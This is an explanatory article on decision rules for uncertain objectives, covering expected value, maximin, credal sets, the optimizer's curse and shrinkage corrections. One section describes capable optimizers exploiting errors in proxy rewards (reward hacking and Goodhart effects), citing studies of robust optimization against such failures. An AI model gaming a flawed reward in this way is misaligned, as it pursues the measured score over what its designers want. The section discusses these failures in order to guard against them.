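# Decision rules between expected value and maximin for uncertain objectives

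## The choice to be made: several possible objectives and one action

A decision rule for uncertain objectives is a procedure for choosing an action when nobody knows which of several standards of value is the right one. People face this problem when they are torn between moral theories, and AI systems face it because their designers can rarely specify exactly what they want. At one end of the range of rules, expected value picks the action with the highest average value across the standards, weighted by the probability of each. At the other end, maximin picks the action whose worst result under any of the standards is least bad. Many rules lie between the two, each with a parameter that sets how much the worst case counts. The main open question about these rules is whether anything better than taste can justify a particular setting.

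### The decision table

The problem can be written as a table in which each row is an action and each column is a value hypothesis, a candidate for the true objective that assigns a number to every action. Each column also has a credence, the probability that its hypothesis is correct. The small example below has three hypotheses and four actions, the last of which is to do nothing.

| Action | H1 (credence 0.6) | H2 (credence 0.3) | H3 (credence 0.1) | Expected value | Worst value |
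|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | −200 | 52 | −200 |
| B | 60 | 50 | −20 | 49 | −20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value rule multiplies each of an option's scores by the credence on its column, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. A's total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × (−200) = 52, three points more than B's, so the rule picks A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the rule as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, extend it to uncertainty about morality, where the scores represent the strength of each moral theory's reasons for an option.

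Maximin chooses the action whose worst value is highest. The worst values are −200, −20, 20 and 0, so it chooses C. The credences don't affect the choice. Even if H3 had a credence of one in a million, maximin would still choose C and give up at least 20 points of expected value.

Neither rule picks B. Yet B's expected value is only three points lower than A's, and its worst result is −20 instead of −200, which looks like a good trade. Most of the rules between expected value and maximin make that trade explicit.

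Maximizing expected value, and not only following a cautious rule, can lead to a middle course. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole dose leaves her with a welfare of 50, and giving it all to Charlotte leaves her with 100. Splitting it leaves each of them with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the dose is not the best option on either hypothesis, but its expected value is 73.5, against 50 for either alternative, and MacAskill and Ord think it would be morally reckless to do anything else. Maximin gives the whole dose to Anne, because that guarantees 50 on both hypotheses, whereas splitting could be worth only 49. The example suggests that maximin is not always the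 prudent choice, since here it gains one point if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and loses 48 if it counts as much as human welfare.

A simpler rule than averaging or comparing worst cases is to act on the most probable hypothesis, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory. In the table, this means following H1 and choosing A. MacAskill and Ord's main objection is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the hypotheses. Suppose H1 is split into three variants, each with a credence of 0.2, and the four actions score the same under each variant as under H1. H2 is now the most probable single hypothesis, so the rule chooses B, although nothing about the actions has changed. The expected value rule and maximin give the same answers before and after the split.

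Minimax regret is another worst-case rule. An action's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best available action under that hypothesis, and the rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest (here B, at 40).

### One common scale

These calculations assume that a point under H1 is worth the same as a point under H3. MacAskill and Ord say that where no such comparison is possible, expected choice-worthiness is undefined and the rule cannot be applied.

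The results in the example depend on this assumption. Stretching H3's scale by a fifth gives A a score of −240 there, B −24 and C 24. The expected value of A drops to 48 and that of B to 48.6, so the expected value rule picks B instead of A. Maximin is sensitive to the zero point of each scale. Adding 100 to every entry in H3's column doesn't change the expected value ranking, since every action gains the same ten points. But the worst value of B is now 50 and that of C is 30, so maximin moves from C to B. In general, expected value needs differences that are comparable across hypotheses, and maximin needs comparable levels.

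The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals for establishing a common scale, all of which have problems. One uses a value that two hypotheses share: if one theory includes only welfare and another includes welfare and beauty, a unit of welfare can count the same in both. This does not help with a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one, which share much less. Another proposal rescales each hypothesis so that all have the same spread of values. If the spread is the gap between the best and worst available options, the exchange rate between two hypotheses changes with the set of options. If it is the variance over all possible options, one must first decide how to weight an infinite set, and there is no obvious principled way to do that.

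Putting value hypotheses on a common scale is probably less difficult when they come from one designer and concern one task than it is for rival moral theories, since such hypotheses will have a good deal in common. Some difficulty remains, but the running example assumes a common scale, as do most of the rules in this field.

### Why the worst column matters

Neglecting a column with a credence of 0.1 is nearly safe for a weak optimizer, but it becomes risky when a system searches a very large set of actions for the highest score, because an action can reach the top either by being good or by exploiting an error in the objective. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator produces a good output and a mediocre one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes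 acceptability with a spurious score that is highest for the bad output, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Sampling from the generator yields an average acceptability of about 0.74, while choosing the output with the highest reward yields 0.4. Larger systems are exposed to the same effect because the evidence behind an objective mostly covers ordinary behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that a stand-in for the true reward can correlate well with it on everything a reference policy does, yet diverge from it without limit in situations that policy never reaches. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that in their model a capable enough optimizer of a fixed objective over outcomes does worse than a policy chosen with no information at all, unless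 the objective carries an impractically large amount of information about the true one. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others or, in an extension, nothing about those outside its own cluster, a strong assumption that they count as a limitation. They also prove that gentle optimization of an imperfect objective can beat the uninformed policy. How soon optimization becomes harmful may depend on the shape of the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that harder optimization keeps helping while true values have heavier tails than the errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as the errors become the heavier-tailed of the two. In the table, strong search tends to find rows like A, which look excellent on the favoured hypotheses and disastrous on one that seemed too improbable to matter.

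The worst case depends on which reward functions are included. Liu and colleagues include every reward function that has an assumed correlation with the stand-in reward on the reference policy's behaviour, then train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour the reference policy never shows, so the system has every reason to avoid such behaviour. For behaviour the reference policy does show, the assumed correlation, which someone has to choose, determines how pessimistic the system is. A low correlation admits more damaging reward functions, and a high one keeps the system close to the stand-in.

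### Risk and ambiguity

Where would a credence of 0.1 on H3 come from? Economists call a situation risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2005) follows this usage. The standard illustration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

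| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

When Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV, they very often preferred I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities can produce both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red.

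Ellsberg acknowledged that his evidence was informal, since it came from hypothetical questions he put to colleagues and acquaintances. It had force because many of them, including L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate, kept to their choices after Ellsberg had shown them the contradiction. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, report that later experiments amply confirmed the pattern, now called ambiguity aversion.

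People who choose like this can be described by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the state of belief is the committee as a whole. For the urn, the set holds every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. A second form of maximin, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the axioms, computes the expected value of each action under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, and 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so the rule chooses I over II and IV over III, which are the choices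 Ellsberg observed. Maximin over the colours themselves cannot explain these choices, because each of the four bets can end with nothing.

Ellsberg thought that looking only at the worst distribution went too far, since it ignores any evidence for a best estimate. He proposed scoring each bet by a weighted average of its expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value over the set. With a prize worth 6 units, a best estimate of one third for each colour, and a weight of 1/4 on that estimate, the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which matches the typical pattern of preferences. As a person sees more balls drawn from the urn and grows more confident in the estimate, its weight should rise and the preferences should move back towards expected value. The weight is an early example of a pessimism strength, the general name for any parameter that moves a rule from expected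 value towards maximin. Ellsberg did not say how to find the right weight, and counted it among the "subjective data to be inferred by an observer or supplied by the individual".

The credences in the running example are much more like the black and yellow balls than like a die. Suppose the credence on H3 varies while H1 stays twice as probable as H2. A has the highest expected value only when the credence on H3 is below about 0.115. B has the highest between there and 0.4, and C has the highest above 0.4. So the recommendation to choose A depends on knowing a credence of 0.1 to within about 0.015, and it is hard to imagine evidence about what people really want that is so precise.

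A credal set makes this uncertainty part of the decision. If the credence on H3 could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, the lowest expected values are 24 for A, about 41 for B, 28 for C and 0 for D, so maximin over the set picks B. If the range extends up to 0.5, the lowest values are −60, about 18, 25 and 0, and the rule picks C. If the set contains only the value 0.1, the rule picks A again. The width of the set is therefore another way to adjust how pessimistic the rule is. At its widest, when the set includes complete certainty in H3, the rule becomes plain maximin over the columns.

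Somebody who has to act on such a table should first correct its entries, because they are estimates and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. This correction may remove some of the apparent need for caution. They should then decide whether to depart from expected value at all. If so, they should choose a form of rule that puts extra weight on bad columns, then set its strength using a statistical guarantee, an experiment or measurements of how people treat ambiguity. Finally, they should test the finished rule on cases like this one before relying on it.

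## Correcting selection bias in the estimates before adding caution

Picking the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value happens to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). Experimenters usually call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has probably overvalued the prize. The standard correction can change the choice of action before any pessimism is added.

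### How large the curse is

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This gap, the expected disappointment, scales with the size of the errors and grows with the number of options. It is 1.54 error standard deviations for ten options, about two for thirty (according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*), and about 3.2 for a thousand.

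The general proof takes three steps. Let V be an estimate, μ a true value, c the chosen option, and k the truly best option.

1. V_c − μ_c is at least V_c − μ_k, because no option has a higher true value than k.
2. V_c − μ_k is at least V_k − μ_k, because c has the highest estimate.
3. V_k − μ_k averages zero, because the estimate of k is unbiased.

So the average overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same proof and notes that this average is zero only if the best option is certain to be chosen.

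Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper suggested. Its simulation of three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ contained a mistake that made the disappointment look too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
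|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A gap of one error standard deviation removes little more than a third of the problem, not three quarters, as the old figures implied. Those figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes.

Noise also distorts the worst case, in the opposite direction. An action's worst value is the lowest of several noisy entries, so it tends to be too low. If an action has the same true value under three hypotheses, and each entry has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the lowest entry will average 0.85 below the truth. Maximin then picks the action with the highest of these minimums, which pushes the estimate back up by an amount that depends on the number of actions. Some of the danger that a cautious rule guards against in an uncorrected table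 is therefore noise.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how good options of this kind usually are. The simplest version uses normal distributions throughout. Suppose that true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and that an estimate v equals the true value μ plus an error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given v is proportional to

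exp( −(μ − m)² / 2τ² − (v − μ)² / 2s² ).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so this is another normal distribution. Expanding the squares gives −½(1/τ² + 1/s²) as the coefficient of μ², and m/τ² + v/s² as the coefficient of μ. The mean of the distribution is the second quantity divided by (1/τ² + 1/s²), and its variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/s²). With some rearranging,

posterior mean = m + b(v − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²), and posterior variance = b·s².

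Shrinkage, the pull towards the prior mean, depends on the factor b, which lies between 0 and 1. A precise estimate has a b near 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one has a b near 0 and ends up close to the prior mean.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the curse because, given the estimates, every option's true value, including the chosen one's, averages its posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that this rule chooses better on average than picking the highest raw estimate. For any set of estimates, it picks the option with the highest average true value, so no other rule using the same estimates can do better on average.

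One way to get the prior is empirical Bayes, which estimates it from the spread of the estimates themselves. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Nine boxes each hold some gold coins, and each carries a label showing the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A tenth box has an exact label of 50. The variance of the nine labels is about 72, and the dice alone produce a variance of about 67. That leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so b is about 0.07, and the highest label, 60, shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact 50. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes, so the tenth was the right choice. The corrected figure of 49.4 is still too high because the dice had raised the labels by about 3.6 on average, and shrinking towards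 the average label of 48.6 does not remove that error.

The correction can be large in practice. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents rewrite a chatbot's instructions, and reports results from a mental health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, the developers randomly assigned users to the current instructions or to one of up to three new versions. They adopted the version with the biggest measured gain in the share of users who came back the next day, if it beat the current one and passed safety checks. Multiplied together, the measured gains give a total improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, the developers fitted a prior to all 19 versions they had tried. They estimated that real gains had a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average measurement error was 3.05%. The first round's winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with an error of 5.00%, and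 its estimate shrank to 1.63%. The fifth round's winner had a smaller measured gain, 5.12%, but its error was only 2.43%, so its estimate shrank less, to 2.56%. The corrected total was 13.2%, less than half the original figure. Simulating the selection process instead gave 11.1%. Both corrections depend on a prior fitted to only 19 versions.

### Two reversals, one of them pessimistic

Shrinkage and pessimism are easy to confuse because both lower the scores of uncertain options. The following table shows two separate choices, P against Q and R against S, both with a prior of mean 0 and variance 16.

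| Option | Raw estimate | Error s.d. | b | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | Posterior mean minus one s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Q | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| R | 12 | 3 | 0.64 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| S | 7 | 1 | 0.94 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

P has a higher raw estimate than Q, but its posterior mean is less than half of Q's, because an estimate of 10 with an error of 6 is weak evidence that P is any good. Q is therefore the better choice even for someone who cares only about expected value.

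R stays ahead of S after the correction, 7.7 to 6.6. Preferring S takes a further step, such as subtracting λ posterior standard deviations from each posterior mean. (The result is a lower confidence bound, which also serves as a learning rule in reinforcement learning.) With λ = 1, S leads 5.6 to 5.3, and it ranks first for any λ above about 0.76. Choosing S lowers the expected value by about 1.1 but cuts the chance of ending up with less than 4 from about 6% to 0.4%. That may be a good trade, but if the prior and the error sizes are right, it is deliberate pessimism that the estimates don't require.

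The distinction is clearer when the prior is better known. Q beats P for any prior standard deviation up to about 11, so that reversal would hold even if the assumed value of 4 were far off. R beats S only if the prior standard deviation is above about 3.2, so with 3 instead of 4, shrinkage alone would favour S. A designer who wants a cautious answer can therefore get one by choosing a narrow prior and calling the result a correction. However, later measurements can test the prior. If true values really have a standard deviation of 4, measurements of the chosen options should on average match their posterior means, and if the prior is too narrow, the average will be higher than predicted. λ cannot be checked this way, because a person who subtracts one standard deviation already expects to do better than the reduced figure.

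The correction can also change which action the expected value rule picks when the expected values are close, as in the running example, where A has 52 and B has 49. Suppose that actions of this kind score 60 on average under H1, with a standard deviation of 40, and that A's entry of 100 has an error of 20. Then b is 0.8 and A's entry shrinks to 92. B's entry of 60 equals the prior mean, so it doesn't change. If the other entries are exact, A's expected value falls to 47.2, below B's 49, and the rule picks B.

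### When the correction is not enough

Shrinkage corrects selection bias if the prior and the error model are right. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments with a correct prior and kept only those whose results passed a threshold. The raw estimates for those experiments were too high, but the corrected estimates were right on average however strict the threshold.

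They then tested shrinkage when its assumptions were false. When the assumed prior mean was wrong, shrinkage did worse the further the true mean was from it. When the true effects had heavier tails than a normal distribution, shrinkage underestimated the rare options that really were outstanding, and in extreme cases it did worse than no correction. Their own method shrinks an estimate less the further it lies from the prior mean. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeats, it reduced the average error of the raw estimates by 21%, while ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12%.

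That method suits settings where extreme estimates are usually real. When an optimizer is searching for errors in an objective, extreme estimates may usually be mistakes. Suppose that the true values have the same prior as before, and that the error has a standard deviation of 2 in 95% of cases but 50 in the other 5%, perhaps because a reward model sometimes fails completely on unfamiliar inputs. An estimate of 8 probably has a small error, and its posterior mean is 6.3. An estimate of 40 is almost certainly a failure, and its posterior mean is about 0.25, whereas the ordinary formula with an error standard deviation of 2 would give 32. *Take Goodhart Seriously* found that hard optimization becomes useless when errors have heavier tails than true values. This example shows why, since beyond a certain point a higher score is evidence of a mistake. The correction requires some idea of how often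 the estimates fail badly, which is hard to learn from ordinary data because such failures are rare there.

Errors shared by several estimates cause a different problem. In Smith and Winkler's example, two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the optimizer's curse disappears. A correction that assumes independence will then lower the winner's estimate for a bias it doesn't have. It will also miss the shared error, because shrinking estimates towards their own average keeps any error in that average. In the running example, one mistaken assumption behind the estimates of A, B and C could make all three look better than doing nothing when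 none of them is.

A common safeguard is to split the data, choosing the option with one half and estimating its value with the other. This works when the errors in the two halves are independent. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that it can fail when both halves are used to fit predictive models, because the models may share a bias. One source of such bias is regularization, which keeps a model's predictions close to simple values where data are scarce. The bias can be tiny on past data but large on the unusual decisions that an optimizer tends to select. They simulated assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluation with fitted models still showed gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in published studies of the real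 problem. They also sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science* and found that 53 evaluated their policies with models in this way.

The simulation shows that accurate, stable models and split data are not enough to make estimated gains reliable. It does not prove that the published gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the refugee-matching teams produced estimates that do not depend on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues accept these as rigorous evidence of gains. A reward model is probably open to the same problem, because it is also a learned function that an optimizer pushes into regions with little data. If nobody can describe an error well enough to correct it, there is a reasonable case for adding some pessimism.

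### Which correction for which purpose

The right correction also depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three aims: predicting how the chosen option will perform, estimating the value of the truly best option, and losing as little as possible by choosing the wrong one. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and their estimates are 9.5 and 11. Picking the higher estimate selects the option worth 9. Its estimate is 2 above its own true value and 1 above the value of the best option, and the choice loses 1. The loss always equals the first error minus the second, so a method that reduces one of the three need not reduce the others.

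In their simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased predictions when two options were nearly tied. It chooses on one half of the data, estimates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the options were far apart, the raw estimate was already good and corrections mostly added noise. Some aggressive corrections made the estimates too low. Comparing the raw estimates on all the data was the best way to choose an option throughout the simulations, because splitting leaves less data to choose with. With 50 people in each group and a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, their formula gives a 16% chance of choosing the worse option. Choosing on half the data raises that to 24%.

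Correcting the estimates improved the choice in the case of P and Q because those estimates differed in reliability. The simulated groups were equally large and equally noisy, so shrinkage pulled all their estimates in by about the same proportion and would not be expected to reorder them. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the related point that the curse lies in the optimistic forecast and the optimizer may still be making good decisions. A designer who only wants to rank actions with equally reliable estimates can skip the correction. It is needed when the estimates differ in reliability, when the winner has to beat a fallback whose value is certain, or when the winner's score under one hypothesis has to be weighed against its scores under others. The last two conditions apply to nearly every decision table with uncertain objectives.

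### Counting the same error twice

A penalty for uncertainty can also offset the curse, so there is a risk of correcting for it twice. If ten options are all worth 0 and their estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's estimate will average 1.54. Subtracting 1.54 error standard deviations from every estimate corrects the winner's estimate on average. Shrinkage with a correct prior also corrects it, by moving every estimate to 0. Doing both puts the winner at −1.54, which would make a sure loss of 1 look better.

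A less obvious version of this mistake is to shrink the estimates but keep multiplying λ by the original errors. After shrinkage, the remaining uncertainty is the posterior standard deviation, which is always smaller than the original error. For R it is 2.4 instead of 3. With the original errors, the choice between R and S flips at a λ of about 0.55 instead of 0.76, so the rule is more pessimistic than intended. The same happens when a team picks λ by trial and error on raw estimates and later adds shrinkage without testing λ again, because the chosen λ was already partly compensating for the curse.

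Regulators have met this problem when assessing health risks. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discuss it as compounding conservatism, in which analysts who make a cautious assumption about each of several uncertainties can end up with more precaution than anybody intended. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors with equal spreads on a logarithmic scale, and an analyst sets each at its 95th percentile. If the logarithms follow normal distributions, the product is at about the 99.8th percentile. Something similar could happen in a decision table, where one small sample might be the reason for a noisy score under H3, a wide credal set around H3's credence, and a large λ. A cautious response to any one of these would be defensible, but a designer who adopted all three would be counting the same thin evidence three times.

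## Deciding whether to depart from expected value at all

Correcting the estimates does not explain why someone would still choose an action with a lower expected value, as a person who prefers S to R does. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether such a choice can be rational. Most of them had uncertainty about facts in mind, but their arguments carry over to uncertain objectives if one treats each value hypothesis as a possible state of the world and accepts a common scale for the values they assign.

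### The argument for a single set of credences

The main argument for expected value is a theorem Savage published in 1954. He started from preferences between acts, where an act is a list of outcomes, one for each state of the world. In the running example, an act is a row and a state is a column. His axioms require, among other things, that a person can rank any two acts and that the rankings are transitive and obey the sure-thing principle. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a single set of probabilities, which an observer could work out from the choices.

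Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, replacing that outcome with a different shared one should not change which act a person prefers. Ellsberg's bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow. Someone who prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV, but Ellsberg's respondents typically preferred I to II and IV to III. The defence of the principle is that if the ball is yellow, the choice makes no difference, and if it isn't, choosing between III and IV is the same as choosing between I and II.

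On this view, a designer should express a worry about a hypothesis through its credence or its payoffs. If she fears that 0.1 is too low for H3, she can raise it to 0.15, and the expected value rule then picks B. If she fears that −200 understates how bad A would be under H3, she can lower that entry. If she also gave the worst case extra weight, she would count the same worry twice.

The weak point is the source of the credence. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease. Five online calculators, given the same medical details, returned answers from 25% to 53%. Savage's theorem gives John a reason to settle on one number, but no reason to choose 25% over 50%. The designer has less evidence than John, because the calculators are based on records of who fell ill, and nobody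 has comparable records of which value hypotheses turned out to be right.

### Weakening the independence axiom

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler looked for axioms that would allow a person to hold a set of distributions. They used mixtures of acts, in which a lottery with known odds decides which of two acts applies.

| Axiom | What it requires |
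|---|---|
| Weak order | A person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, preserves their ranking |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
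| Uncertainty aversion | If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either |
| Non-degeneracy | At least one act is better than another |

Standard expected utility theory has a stronger version of the second axiom, in which mixing with any third act preserves the ranking. Ellsberg's urn gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose the bets on red and on black are each mixed, half and half, with a bet on yellow. The red mixture wins with a chance between 1/6 and 1/2. The black mixture wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, because the yellow bet gains whatever chance the black bet loses. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore prefer red to black but the black mixture to the red one. A constant act pays the same in every state, so it cannot offset another act's uncertainty, and mixing with it should preserve the ranking.

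The proof that these axioms lead to maximin has four main steps.

1. Constant acts involve no ambiguity. Among them, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function.
2. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let a be the act's list of utilities, one for each state, and let I(a) be the utility of that constant act.
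3. Certainty independence implies that adding a number c to every utility in the list raises I(a) by c, and that multiplying them all by a positive number multiplies I(a) by the same number. Uncertainty aversion then implies that I(a + b) is at least I(a) + I(b).
4. A function with these properties that also never falls when an entry rises is the minimum of a set of linear functions. Each linear function has non-negative weights that add up to one, so it is an expected value under some probability distribution.

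I(a) is then the lowest expected value of a over a set C of distributions, so choosing the act with the highest I(a) is maximin over a credal set. If the stronger independence axiom held, I(a + b) would equal I(a) + I(b), and C would contain only one distribution.

The axioms place no limit on the size of C, which can be a single distribution or the set of every possible distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences determine C uniquely, but this only recovers the degree of pessimism she already has. A designer still has to decide how pessimistic to be.

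### A different prior for each menu

Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, proved a result in the 1940s that narrows the disagreement between the two sides. If there are finitely many hypotheses and a person may choose between actions at random, then an action that is not best under any prior is worse than some other available choice under every hypothesis. Statisticians therefore call the set of actions that are best under some prior a complete class.

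Suppose X scores 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, Y scores the reverse, and Z scores 4 under both. Maximin without randomizing picks Z, but no prior makes Z the best action, since X or Y always has an expected value of at least 5. Tossing a coin between X and Y has an expected value of 5 under each hypothesis, so it beats Z whichever is true. More generally, if randomizing is allowed, any action that nothing else beats under every hypothesis maximizes expected value under some prior. To prove this, one can plot every choice as a point with one coordinate per hypothesis, so that the randomized choices fill in a convex shape. Any such action lies on the shape's edge, where a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the tilt of that surface gives the weights of the prior.

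When randomizing is possible, maximin's choice also maximizes expected value under the least favourable prior, which is the one that makes the expected value of the best available action as low as possible. In the running example, this prior puts a credence of 1 on H3, and the best action is C, with an expected value of 20. If the credence on H3 must lie between 0.05 and 0.2, the least favourable credence is 0.2, and the best action is B, with an expected value of about 41.

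A designer can therefore check a pessimistic choice by working out the credence it implies and asking whether anyone holds it. When the doctor Susan uses maximin, she gives Anne the whole dose. An expected value maximizer would do the same only if their credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully were at most 1/49, or about 2%, but Susan's credence is one half.

For any single menu, pessimism amounts to a choice of prior, but the implied prior changes with the menu. Suppose the designer also has to choose between E, a safeguard that scores 200 if H3 is right and 0 otherwise, and F, which scores 15 under every hypothesis. With the same range of credences on H3, the lowest expected value of E is 10, so maximin picks F. An expected value maximizer would pick F only if the credence on H3 were below 0.075. But maximin also picks B over A, which implies a credence above about 0.115. No single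 credence explains both choices, because maximin uses a high credence on H3 for options that do badly if H3 is right and a low one for options that do well.

This has a drawback if the total value is the sum of the values of the two choices. The expected totals for each pair of choices at the two ends of the range are as follows.

| Pair | Credence on H3 of 0.05 | Credence on H3 of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
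| A and E | 76 | 64 |
| A and F | 81 | 39 |
| B and E | 63 | 81 |
| B and F | 68 | 56 |

If the pessimist makes the choices one at a time, she ends up with B and F. A and E have a higher expected total than B and F at both ends of the range, and therefore at every credence in between. Applying maximin to the four pairs together selects A and E, because the safeguard offsets A's losses under H3. An expected value maximizer with a credence of 0.1 would also pick A and E.

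The same credal set can therefore produce very different amounts of caution, depending on how one groups the decisions. A designer who selects one policy for everything the system will ever do faces a single menu, and for her, choosing a credal set amounts to choosing a prior. A system that applies the rule separately to each choice has no fixed prior, and its combined choices can have lower expected value than another available combination under every distribution in the set.

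### The dispute over irrationality

Results like these led Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, to reject the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They counted a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after its implications are explained. They argued that the explanation should include what happens when information arrives in stages, so Savage's refusal to change his own answers may not meet that standard.

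Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives an example about sunk costs that also works with Ellsberg's original urn. Before the draw, a person can buy a contract that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she guesses red or black and wins $100 if she is right. Without the contract, planning to guess red amounts to bet I and planning to guess black amounts to bet II, so she plans to guess red. With the contract, the same plans amount to bets III and IV, so she plans to guess black. If she keeps to her plan, her guess depends on whether she bought a contract that can no longer pay anything.

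If she ignores the contract and changes her plan instead, she may want to avoid information. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket costing 50 cents pays $1.10 on heads. Its lowest expected value is a loss of 6 cents, so she refuses it, and she refuses a matching ticket on tails for the same reason. Now suppose a fair coin decides which ticket she is offered. If she has to commit before seeing the fair coin's result, her chance of winning is exactly one half and she expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts. If she sees the result first, she will refuse whichever ticket she is offered, so she would pay almost 5 cents not to see it.

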